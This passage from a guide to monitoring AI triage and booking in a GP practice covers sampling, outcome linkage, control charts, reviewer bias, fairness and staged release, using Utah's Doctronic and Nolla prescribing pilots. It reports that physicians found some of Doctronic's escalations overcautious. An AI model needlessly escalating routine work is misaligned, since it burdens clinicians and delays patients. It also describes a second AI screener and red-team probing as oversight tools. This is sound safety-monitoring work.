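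Random sampling is much worse at finding a few dangerous cases. If three of the 7,500 patients have an urgent problem that the system missed, a 10 per cent sample has a 90 per cent chance of missing each one and a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of missing all three. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the GPs would have to read about 63 per cent of the cases. At a minute each, that would take 79 hours a month, while approving all 7,500 in advance would take only 125 hours.

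### Reading more of the risky cases

With the same 750 reviews, the practice could read every case in a group where it expects more errors, such as patients over 80, repeat contacts and decisions just above the confidence threshold. If this group has 500 cases, the GPs would read all of them and a random 250 of the remaining 7,000.

If they find ten errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 10 + 28 = 38 errors in 7,500 cases, or 0.5 per cent, because each reviewed case in the second group represents 28 cases. Reporting 11 errors in 750 reviews, or 1.5 per cent, would overstate the error rate. The figure of 28 is very uncertain, since one error in 250 reviews is consistent with anything from one to about 150 errors in the whole second group.

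This plan depends on the practice knowing which cases are risky. The GPs will read all three urgent cases if they are in the risky group, but if all three are among the other 7,000, the sample will miss all of them 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under simple random sampling. The practice therefore needs the random part of the sample to check whether it has chosen the right groups.

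### Following patients after the decision

Outcome linkage matches the system's decisions to what later happened to the patients. It covers every case and shows clinicians which ones are most worth reviewing.

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 98,946 calls to NHS 111 in north-west England. A call handler without clinical training had triaged each caller, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, had triaged them again. The researchers matched the calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours. They counted possible under-triage if the clinician had decided the patient could wait more than six hours and one of two things followed.

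- The emergency department rated the patient as needing immediate or very urgent care. This happened to 493 patients, 16 per cent of all those who received such a rating.
- A hospital admitted the patient. This happened to 1,477 patients, 19 per cent of all those admitted.

Together the two definitions identified 1,725 calls, or 1.7 per cent. Many of these were probably not errors. Of the 1,477 admitted patients, 937 went home within a day, and the hospital had recorded 66 of those admissions as planned. An illness can also get worse after a sound decision. Someone therefore still has to read the cases found through linkage and decide which were mistakes.

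In this study, it was most useful for revealing patterns that no single case could show. For the admission measure, the odds of possible under-triage were 5.6 times as high at one service as at another, and they varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95 per cent of clinicians. These comparisons took account of patients' age, sex, deprivation and main symptom. The odds were also higher for calls under five minutes and calls between midnight and 6 am. A practice can break down its own results by protocol sheet, software release, time of day and length of message.

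A patient may also go to hospital against advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017. Of the callers whom the service sent to self-care, primary care or another service, 10.8 per cent went to an emergency department. Hospitals admitted 39.2 per cent of them, compared with 38.2 per cent of patients who attended after the service had sent an ambulance or told them to go. Those who attended after milder advice were therefore often seriously ill. Some of them may have followed the advice, since it included seeing a GP within an hour, and the GP may have sent them to hospital.

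Sexton and colleagues set a time limit of 24 hours so that the visit would probably concern the same problem, while *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform* describes NHS 111 research that allowed 48 hours. A longer limit includes more illnesses that develop slowly, but also more unrelated visits. If one patient in 400 visits an emergency department in any 48 hours for an unrelated reason, 7,500 decisions a month will be followed by about 19 such visits. The practice should compare its rate with the rate for similar patients whom staff triaged.

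*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* recommends pairing a specific symptom with a specific disease to find errors, and describes counting all return visits as a poor way to do so. In its example, reviewers start with a stroke and check earlier visits for symptoms that may have been its first sign. If headaches are more common in those visits than expected, clinicians have probably been missing strokes among patients with headaches. The invented practice could pair sore throats with later admissions for an abscess or sepsis, and blood-pressure bookings with later admissions for stroke or low sodium.

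| Signal | Time after the decision | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit or admission after a minor complaint | 7 days | A missed red flag |
| Admission for stroke, heart attack or low sodium after a blood-pressure request | Until the appointment takes place | A follow-up that should have been sooner |
| Second contact about any problem | 7 days | Wrong or unclear advice |
| Death from any cause | 30 days | Any serious error |
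| Complaint from a patient, or concern from staff or a pharmacist | Any time | Errors that never led to hospital |

These windows are examples. For recalls, the practice needs hospital letters and discharge notices within days. National datasets are more complete but can arrive too late to help a particular patient. Sexton and colleagues' results, for example, appeared in 2025 but concern calls from 2019 and 2020.

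Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, conclude that no single method is enough to find diagnostic errors. Search rules depend on accurate records, clinicians don't always know about their own errors, and patients and clinicians may disagree about what counts as an error. The paper describes a common two-stage approach: one or more of these sources is used to select cases, and a clinician then reviews the records in a standard way. In one hospital, reminders, time set aside for reflection and monthly progress reports led doctors to report more suspected errors.

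The review should also include people who give up before getting a decision. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* found that about 10 per cent of calls from adults registered with Bradford GPs ended before triage. Those callers who later went to an emergency department arrived a median of nine hours after the call, compared with seven hours for callers who had completed triage. The practice should match its abandoned online forms to hospital visits as well.

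### Checking every follow-up

Scheduling errors are easier to find because software can compare every patient's dates each night. The practice lists follow-ups booked after the latest safe date, overdue follow-ups, and missed or cancelled appointments that haven't been rebooked.

The list must start from doctors' instructions rather than patients' requests. If a doctor orders 1,500 reviews and only 1,400 patients ask for an appointment, checking the system's bookings will not reveal the other 100, and it would not have revealed the missed appointment in Columbus.

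### Screening every transcript

A second AI system can read all 7,500 conversations and flag decisions that look wrong, but the practice then has to measure the errors of both systems. GPs can find out how many flags are false by reading the flagged conversations. To find errors the second system missed, they must also read some of the conversations it did not flag.

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of expert judgements with a large number of AI ones. Suppose the screener flags 90 of the 7,500 decisions, or 1.2 per cent. In a random sample of 750, it flags seven, while the GPs, who don't see its flags, find six errors. In the sample, then, the screener overcounts errors by one in 750, or 0.13 per cent. Subtracting this from 1.2 per cent gives an estimated error rate of 1.07 per cent, or 80 bad decisions. The GPs' sample alone would have given an estimate of 60, because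 by chance it contained fewer flagged cases than usual.

In its simplest form, the method improves the estimate only if the screener and the GPs disagree less often than errors occur. A screener with many false alarms, as in Stamatis and colleagues' first audit, would make the estimate less certain. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes weighting several AI predictors by how much they reduce uncertainty, and asking experts to label more of the cases where the predictions are uncertain.

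The same sample gives a poor estimate of how many errors the screener misses. If the screener flagged five of the six errors the GPs found, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 36 to almost 100 per cent. The practice should therefore also test it on a few hundred transcripts with planted errors. The screener should use a model from a different family than the triage system's.

Formal monitoring of this kind is rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes much existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

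### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the practice averages four overdue follow-ups a week. A week with seven may be bad luck or the first sign of a fault. A control chart helps to tell them apart by plotting each week's count against limits that counts would rarely cross by chance alone. For counts of rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so here it is 2. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, which is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10.

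That limit catches a sudden large rise but can miss a modest one that lasts for weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess from week to week. The practice wants to detect a rise from four overdue follow-ups a week to six, so it subtracts the midpoint, five, from each week's count and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, so good weeks long ago can't offset a current rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes 8.

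| Week | Overdue follow-ups | Count minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No week came near the control chart's limit of 10 overdue follow-ups, but the last five weeks had 34 in total, when the practice would expect 20.

For rarer events, a CUSUM chart can be updated after each patient. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used one to track how often babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth at a hospital in Bristol. Among first-time mothers, this had happened in 0.60 per cent of births between 2001 and 2004. They designed the chart to detect a 50 per cent rise in the odds. Under their formula, each baby in poor condition adds about 0.40 to the running total,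 and every other baby subtracts about 0.003. The alarm limit was a total of 1.

In a replay of the births of 2005, the chart raised an alarm at the 755th birth, after seven babies had been born in poor condition. It restarted from zero and raised a second alarm at the 1,387th birth, after six more. The rates of babies born in poor condition in the periods before the two alarms were 0.93 and 0.95 per cent. Because this was a replay, nobody knows whether an alarm at the time would have helped staff to prevent later cases.

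A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. In simulations, a limit of 1 gave a false alarm after 1,730 births on average and detected a real 50 per cent rise after 710. A limit of 1.5 gave a false alarm after 4,420 births but took 1,300 to detect the rise. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* uses simulation to set limits that give a chosen probability of a false alarm, taking account of a hospital's volume and mix of patients. The practice can do the same with its past figures.

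An alarm shows that the count has probably changed, but not why. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first, because receptionists may have started to record overdue follow-ups properly. If the rise is real, the cause determines whether the partners should narrow the delegation.

### Biased reviewers and biased outcomes

A reviewer who sees the system's answer tends to agree with it. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists judged 4,283 photographs of people's mouths in Taiwan with the AI's ratings in view. They still rejected 56 of the 68 lesions it had rated high-risk and found four high-risk lesions that it had rated lower or missed, so its sensitivity was 12 out of 16. But the researchers acknowledge that seeing the ratings may have inflated agreement. Because no group judged the photographs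 blind, nobody can tell how many more lesions were missed.

In the practice, the GP therefore reads the patient's message and record and chooses a disposition before seeing the system's. She also needs to judge without knowing what happened next, since an innocent remark about a stiff neck looks ominous once she knows that the patient had meningitis. If she reviewed only patients who had gone to hospital, she could guess the outcome, so the practice includes others who had not. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* drew on a similar set of American primary care records, which combined 886 chosen for unexpected admissions or return visits with 414 controls.

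Even objective outcomes can mislead, because the system's decision changes what happens to the patient. Suppose the system escalates 100 patients, 30 of whom would have been admitted to hospital without help. A nurse acts quickly and prevents 20 of those admissions. The records show only 10 admissions, so 10 per cent of the alerts look justified when the true figure was 30 per cent. A manager might then raise the alert threshold for the kind of patients the alerts had protected.

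Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe this bias in a model that predicts hospital readmission. If clinicians give extra care to the patients it rates as high-risk, those ratings look less accurate than they are, and its low-risk ratings can look more accurate. A related problem, verification bias, arises when only some patients have the test that would reveal an illness. If the system sends home a patient with an abscess and nobody examines them, the decision can count as correct because the abscess was never found.

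Looking only at patients who received no extra care avoids the first problem, but if staff act on nearly every warning, few high-risk patients may be left to review. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that its performance has got worse.

Randomly choosing who gets extra care would remove the bias. The practice can't ethically ignore red flags at random, but it can randomly choose other patients for extra care. Each month, a nurse could phone 50 randomly chosen patients whom the system handled without staff, which may uncover problems missing from the records. Fifty calls that find no problem are still consistent with an error rate as high as 6 per cent, but 600 such calls over a year lower that limit to 0.5 per cent. For escalated patients,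 the practice can record the urgency the nurse assigns at first contact, before treatment changes the outcome.

### Results for each group of patients

A good average can hide poor care for some patients, so the practice should report results by age, sex, language, disability and ethnicity, though few published studies of AI triage do. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with averages, using invented figures for patients who needed urgent care. The confidence intervals below are calculated from these figures.

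| Group | Urgent patients | Recognised as urgent | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |
| White, most deprived | 180 | 150 | 83% | 77–88% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 70 | 78% | 68–85% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 55 | 69% | 58–78% |

Overall sensitivity is 83 per cent, even though the system misses nearly a third of urgent patients in the last group. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating when sensitivity in any group is below 80 per cent or the gap between groups exceeds five percentage points.

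The invented practice would need years to produce this table, which requires 550 urgent patients. The practice may see about 50 a month among all its requests, and far fewer among the ones it delegates. The rule of three also applies within each group. If 40 patients used an interpreter last month and reviewers found no errors in their cases, the error rate for that group could still be 7.5 per cent. For rare clinical errors, the practice has to pool its data with other practices that use the same release.

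Reviewers can detect differences between patient groups much sooner in everyday events, such as late bookings, abandoned forms, escalations and waits. Averages can mislead, however. Patients who use an interpreter might wait a median of three hours for a call, like everyone else, while one in ten of them waits more than a day. Gao and Xie therefore ask for the 90th percentile of each delay as well as the median. They warn against using current performance as the standard of fairness, since existing delays may already be unequal. They also warn against setting looser targets for particular groups without a documented clinical reason. When a system allocates scarce places, they want reviewers to examine who moved down the queue.

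Comparing many groups produces false alarms. If the practice makes 20 comparisons a month and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect one a month. It can wait for a second month's data before concluding that a small gap is real, provided the delay puts nobody in danger. Patients with no recorded ethnicity or language need a separate row, because they may differ from the rest.

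### No-show prediction and double booking

Appointment software can produce unequal waits even if its predictions are accurate. Many clinics book two people into one slot to avoid losing time when patients miss appointments. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* describes predictive overbooking, in which a model estimates each patient's chance of attending and the software double-books those who seem likely to miss their appointments. In the paper's example, Black patients have a lower predicted chance of attending, so the software puts more of them into shared slots.

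Suppose the software books two patients into the same slot, and each has a 60 per cent chance of attending. A patient who turns up will find the other there 60 per cent of the time, and one of the two will have to wait, so each patient who attends has a 30 per cent chance of waiting behind the other. A patient with a slot to herself does not face this wait. The burden of other patients' missed appointments therefore falls on those who came despite the prediction.

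The reasons patients miss appointments make this harder to defend. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* attributes no-shows partly to extenuating circumstances and barriers to access, and cites rates from 3 to 80 per cent depending on the clinic and its patients. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* notes that long waits can also discourage patients from coming back. A patient kept waiting by a double booking could therefore miss her next appointment, which would lower her predicted attendance and make another double booking more likely.

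Researchers have continued to improve predictions of missed appointments. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, a 2025 study of a children's clinic, the model scored 0.90 on telehealth appointments, meaning that 90 per cent of the time it gave a patient who missed an appointment a higher no-show risk than one who attended. Its developers intend it to guide "strategic double booking". A higher score would help the clinic fill its slots, but it would not show which patients wait longer because of double booking.

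A practice can change its booking rule without changing how it predicts no-shows. It could give every patient their own slot and offer those at high risk of not attending a phone call, help with transport or a choice of times. If it does double-book, its monthly review should show, for each group, how many patients shared a slot and how long those who attended waited.

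## Extending, narrowing and stopping the delegation

Reviewing decisions protects future patients only if the practice acts on what it finds. A long run of good decisions may justify giving the system more freedom, and the practice should restrict it after a dangerous error. The partners should decide in advance what evidence each change requires and who may make the change, because they will find it harder to be strict once the system is saving everyone time.

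### Release in stages

In a staged release, reviewers first check every decision before it takes effect, then check every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample afterwards.

Suppose the invented practice's system settles 1,500 of its 2,000 delegated requests a month and escalates the rest. At one minute each, checking all 1,500 takes a clinician 25 hours a month, whether before or after the decisions take effect. The second stage therefore saves no clinician time, but patients get faster answers, and the practice can see how the system performs when nobody catches mistakes before they take effect, while a clinician still reads every case. Nearly all the time saved comes in the third stage, when checking a 10 per cent sample takes two and a half hours a month.

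### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

The fullest public record of such a release probably comes from Utah, which is testing AI that renews prescriptions. The system decides whether a patient should continue taking a drug, so its results are weak evidence of how well AI sorts requests or books appointments. The record still shows how a regulator designed the stages and what happened when doctors objected.

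The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its first agreement on renewals is with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft.

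A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If its guidelines support a renewal, it can send the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. But if the system can't match the patient to the label, it gives them only an email address for technical support, which is a poor handover for someone running out of tablets.

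Schedule B of the agreement sets three phases.

1. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal decision afterwards.
3. Physicians then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gave a total of 250 patients, which matches Schedule B. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so the per-class figure would require at least 2,250 reviews.

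The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the roughly 190 drugs on the list, about four would be taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which can cause serious bleeding. Even if all four decisions were correct, the true error rate for these drugs could still be over 50 per cent.

Schedule B also lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. It doesn't specify how soon after a renewal the second-phase review must happen, or what result would send the pilot back a phase. The Office can stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but neither the company nor its critics can tell from the agreement how much disagreement between physicians and the AI would be too much.

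### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before agreeing to the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the escalations overcautious.

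| Of every 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal: 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated: 28 | 19 | 9 (thought it overcautious) |

Overall, then, physicians and the AI agreed on about 85 requests in 100.

A second physician reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. This procedure could only raise the original figure of 91 per cent, because the second physician did not check the renewals that the first had approved. A second physician might have disagreed with some of those too.

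If 1,000 requests in the second phase produced the same results, the AI would renew about 720 prescriptions. In about 22 of these cases, the remaining 3 per cent, two physicians would both have wanted more information first, but the patient would have the drug before either of them saw the case.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask a necessary question, they could make the same mistake. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small, and neither its report nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases. If physicians had agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 84 to 95 per cent. The state has started an independent review.

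The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its own safety update about three months after launch. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The Office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the state's medical board, state officials wrote that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

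The absence of reported incidents is only partly reassuring, because a patient who has a side effect weeks later may not connect it with the renewal. Physicians had also approved every prescription, so the update couldn't show how safe the system would be without them.

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the programme, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase and that physicians would check only 10 per cent of cases in the second, whereas Schedule B requires them to check every case. If physicians checked all of 1,000 cases and found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 0.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if they checked only 100 and found none.

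### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it launched. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

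Similarly, the American College of Physicians wrote that renewals are often more complex than they appear, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected to treating them as low-risk administration.

State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was already operating at the normal standard of care. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the programme before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. The officials also invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

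The reply argues fairly strongly against stopping the first phase, but it is weaker on the board's main objection, which concerns what happens when physicians no longer approve each renewal. The officials wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second phase, but gave no figure. The board was also right that it should have heard about the programme earlier. The state seems to have accepted this in practice, because it later set up a joint working group with the board.

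A practice can avoid some of this conflict by involving the people who will have to deal with the system's mistakes, such as nurses and local pharmacists, before it agrees the stages.

### Medical records and riskier drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed another criticism in a memorandum of 6 May. Doctronic could see which drugs a patient had collected, but not necessarily their medical record. A pharmacy record doesn't show recent blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a hospital letter saying a doctor has stopped the drug. The Office considered three options.

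- Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- Option C would change nothing.

The Office chose option B. It argued that option A would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, about 22 per cent of adults in Utah by one estimate. Pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill using only their own records, and many ordinary renewals receive little individual attention. These are good reasons not to require only the AI to have perfect information. But the Office conceded that a full record matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles.

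Two of the Office's other arguments are weaker. It relied partly on physicians reviewing every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but that review ends with the first phase. It also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring blood tests for several drugs on the list. One was chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug closely related to the thiazide that lowered the man's sodium in the running example. The Office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about day 90.

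For the three drugs that can cause bleeding, it proposed asking about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and referring any "yes" to a physician. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and applied the same reasoning to similar drugs. The state's slides list one drug as removed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) later reported that the state had dropped two but did not name them.

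These changes are an example of narrowing. The state kept the programme running but proposed removing the cases where a mistake could do the most harm and adding checks to others. The invented practice could likewise send every patient on a thiazide to staff while it tests a new question about nausea.

### Scope creep

Scope creep is the gradual extension of a system beyond the work originally approved. TechTarget reported a warning about it from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who wrote about the Utah pilot in JAMA Health Forum. She argued that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, its supplier may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's slides list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

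Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hoped to add drugs, including some injectable ones, once the system had proved safe. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians had found some escalations overcautious. Either change might be sensible, but results from the cautious system would not show how often the less cautious one makes mistakes.

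The agreement controls new drugs better than it controls changes to the software. Doctronic may renew only the listed drugs and needs the Office's written approval to change its proposal. But the proposal already provides for continuous improvement, including training the AI on clinical outcomes, and does not require the phases to restart after an update. Physicians might therefore review a different version of the software for the 250th patient than for the first.

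Small extensions can also add up. Suppose the invented practice adds one minor complaint every three months, each slightly harder to sort than the last. After two years, the system sorts eight more complaints, which the partners might never have approved all together. They should therefore compare each proposal with the original delegation as well as the latest version.

### Nolla Health and the other pilots

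Utah went further in October 2026, when it let an AI app from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. HealthDay reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels. The app analyses a face scan and the patient's medical history. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the app may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, and exclusions include pregnancy and a weakened immune system.

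Two physicians review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, citing the agreement, adds that this stage lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly after the AI has issued them. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent each month.

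Nolla's pilot is in some respects more carefully designed than Doctronic's. The drugs are less dangerous, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The company must report how often its AI agrees with the physicians. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the rate was over 96 per cent in Nolla's own internal tests.

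HealthDay lists two more pilots. August AI would renew medicines for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The practice should copy this requirement, because a patient count alone would let a system move to less oversight even if its results were poor. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals, so its officials will soon have many more results to assess.

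### What the stages can prove

By the rule of three, a run of cases with no serious errors gives an upper limit on the true rate.

| Stage, if reviewers find no serious error | Doctronic | Upper limit | Nolla | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 patients | 1.2% | 100 patients | 3% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 0.3% | 400 patients | 0.75% |

A rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. That would be tolerable if the worst outcome were dry skin, but not if it were a major bleed. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do. These limits apply only if the reviewers would have noticed an error and the system stayed the same throughout.

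Agreement rates are also imprecise. Suppose a service must reach 95 per cent agreement over 100 cases before it moves to the next stage. Agreement in exactly 95 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 89 to 98 per cent, so a service could pass even if its true rate is below 95 per cent.

| True agreement | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 95% | 62% |
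| 97% | 92% |

A system that exactly meets the standard would fail the test more than a third of the time, and one at 93 per cent would pass almost a third of the time. If the company could retest the 93 per cent system each month until it passed, the system would have a 64 per cent chance of passing within three months. A practice should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

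Even perfect agreement would not prove that a system is safe. A clinician who reads only what the AI collected can make the same mistake as the AI, as happened when a supervising clinician cleared the same 10 cataract patients as Dora. An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, although one may concern the choice between two similar creams and another a pregnant patient. Like overall accuracy, it can be high when most cases are routine, even if the software never recognises an exception.

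The partners should therefore count serious errors separately and keep checking what happened to patients.

### When the practice moves forward or back

The practice has completed its final test, a month of prior review, and uses the results to decide whether to start the second stage. The figures below are examples.

| Stage | What clinicians check | When it moves forward | When it moves back |
|---|---|---|---|
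| 1. Prior review | Every decision, before it takes effect | After a month that meets the pass mark | It can't go further back, but the partners can end the trial |
| 2. Full retrospective review | Minor complaints within a day, follow-ups within a week | After 3,000 decisions in a row with no serious error | To stage 1 if clinicians correct more than 1 per cent of decisions in a month |
| 3. Sample review | A random 10 per cent and all cases in the riskier groups, while software checks every date | There is no further stage | To stage 2 if a control chart raises an alarm that nobody can explain within two working days |

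A serious error is any decision that delayed urgent care or could have caused lasting harm. If one occurs at any stage, the practice suspends the system before deciding which stage of delegation should apply.

Delegation changes separately for each kind of request. If the system decides 1,050 follow-ups and 450 minor complaints a month, follow-ups can reach 3,000 decisions in about three months, but minor complaints will need almost seven. Combining the two counts would be a mistake, because thousands of correct bookings are almost no evidence of how well the system handles sore throats. Months in which clinicians missed too many planted errors don't count toward the 3,000.

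Moving to a later stage requires a recorded vote of the partners, but the clinical owner alone can order a return to an earlier one. An unnecessary return from stage 3 to stage 2 takes up at most about 22 hours of clinician time a month, whereas a delayed return could harm a patient.

Permission to use the system also expires after 12 months unless the partners renew it, so someone has to examine the system even if it has caused no obvious trouble. Utah's agreement with Doctronic similarly runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

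### Stopping at once

Some events are too serious to wait for a monthly meeting.

| Event | What stops |
|---|---|
| The system gives a routine disposition to a patient whose message contained a red flag, even if no harm followed | All sheets, because they share the same red-flag check |
| A patient suffers serious harm that a better question or rule could have prevented | The sheet concerned |
| The red-flag check, the audit trail or the escalation queue fails | All sheets, automatically |
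| The model or protocol in use differs from the approved release | All sheets, automatically |
| A request is missing from the daily count and staff can't find it by closing time | All sheets |

The first rule will sometimes stop a system that is working as well as expected. If one in 200 of the 600 monthly minor complaints is urgent, the practice receives three urgent cases a month. A red-flag check with 95 per cent sensitivity would miss about one every seven months. The partners should know this before they adopt the rule. If they find the interruptions too frequent, they should improve the check or stop delegating minor complaints, because relaxing the rule would only hide the missed cases.

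An overloaded escalation queue is not a reason to stop the system, because stopping it would add to the queue. When the queue is overloaded, the practice needs more staff, or it can return minor complaints to a nurse while the system continues to book follow-ups.

Any clinician, the reception lead or the practice manager can stop the system with one switch in the booking software, without anyone's agreement or proof that something is wrong. In Utah, by contrast, the Office and Doctronic could end the pilot at any time, but the doctors on the licensing board could only ask for it to end. The practice's supplier may also stop the system, but only the clinical owner and a second partner together may restart it, and they must record the cause and why it is now safe to continue.

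The system also works at night, when nobody is watching it. The automatic stops still apply, and a partner on call can use the switch from home. If no partner is available, the system only collects requests for the morning.

If the practice stops the delegation, staff must handle about 75 requests a day that the system would have settled. Staff who haven't booked a blood-pressure review for a year may have forgotten the rules, so the practice switches the system off for one planned day every three months, which also tests the off switch.

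### Patients already in the system

When the reception lead stops the system, some patients may be partway through answering its questions, and others may already have received a wrong decision.

- Patients who are answering questions see a message that staff have taken over, with a time by which someone will contact them and advice on when to call 999. Their answers go to staff, who don't assume that an unfinished form is harmless.
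- Patients with a booked appointment keep it. Cancelling every booking could do more harm than the fault did. Staff check the bookings in order of risk, starting with any patients the fault may have affected.
- Patients whom the system sent to self-care or a pharmacy in the past seven days receive a call if the fault could have changed that advice.
- Escalated cases stay with the person who already has them, under the same time limit.

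If the average follow-up is two weeks away, about 500 future bookings will need checking. At a minute each, that takes just over eight hours, so the practice needs to know who can help. The seven-day list, with about 105 patients, comes first because a throat infection can become dangerous within hours.

### Changes that restart the stages

Change control means deciding which changes need fresh evidence before the practice adopts them. A small software change can have a large effect on patients, so the practice classifies changes by their possible effects.

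| Change | What the practice must do |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the language model, or changes its instructions | Repeat all the tests, then restart at stage 1 for every sheet that uses it |
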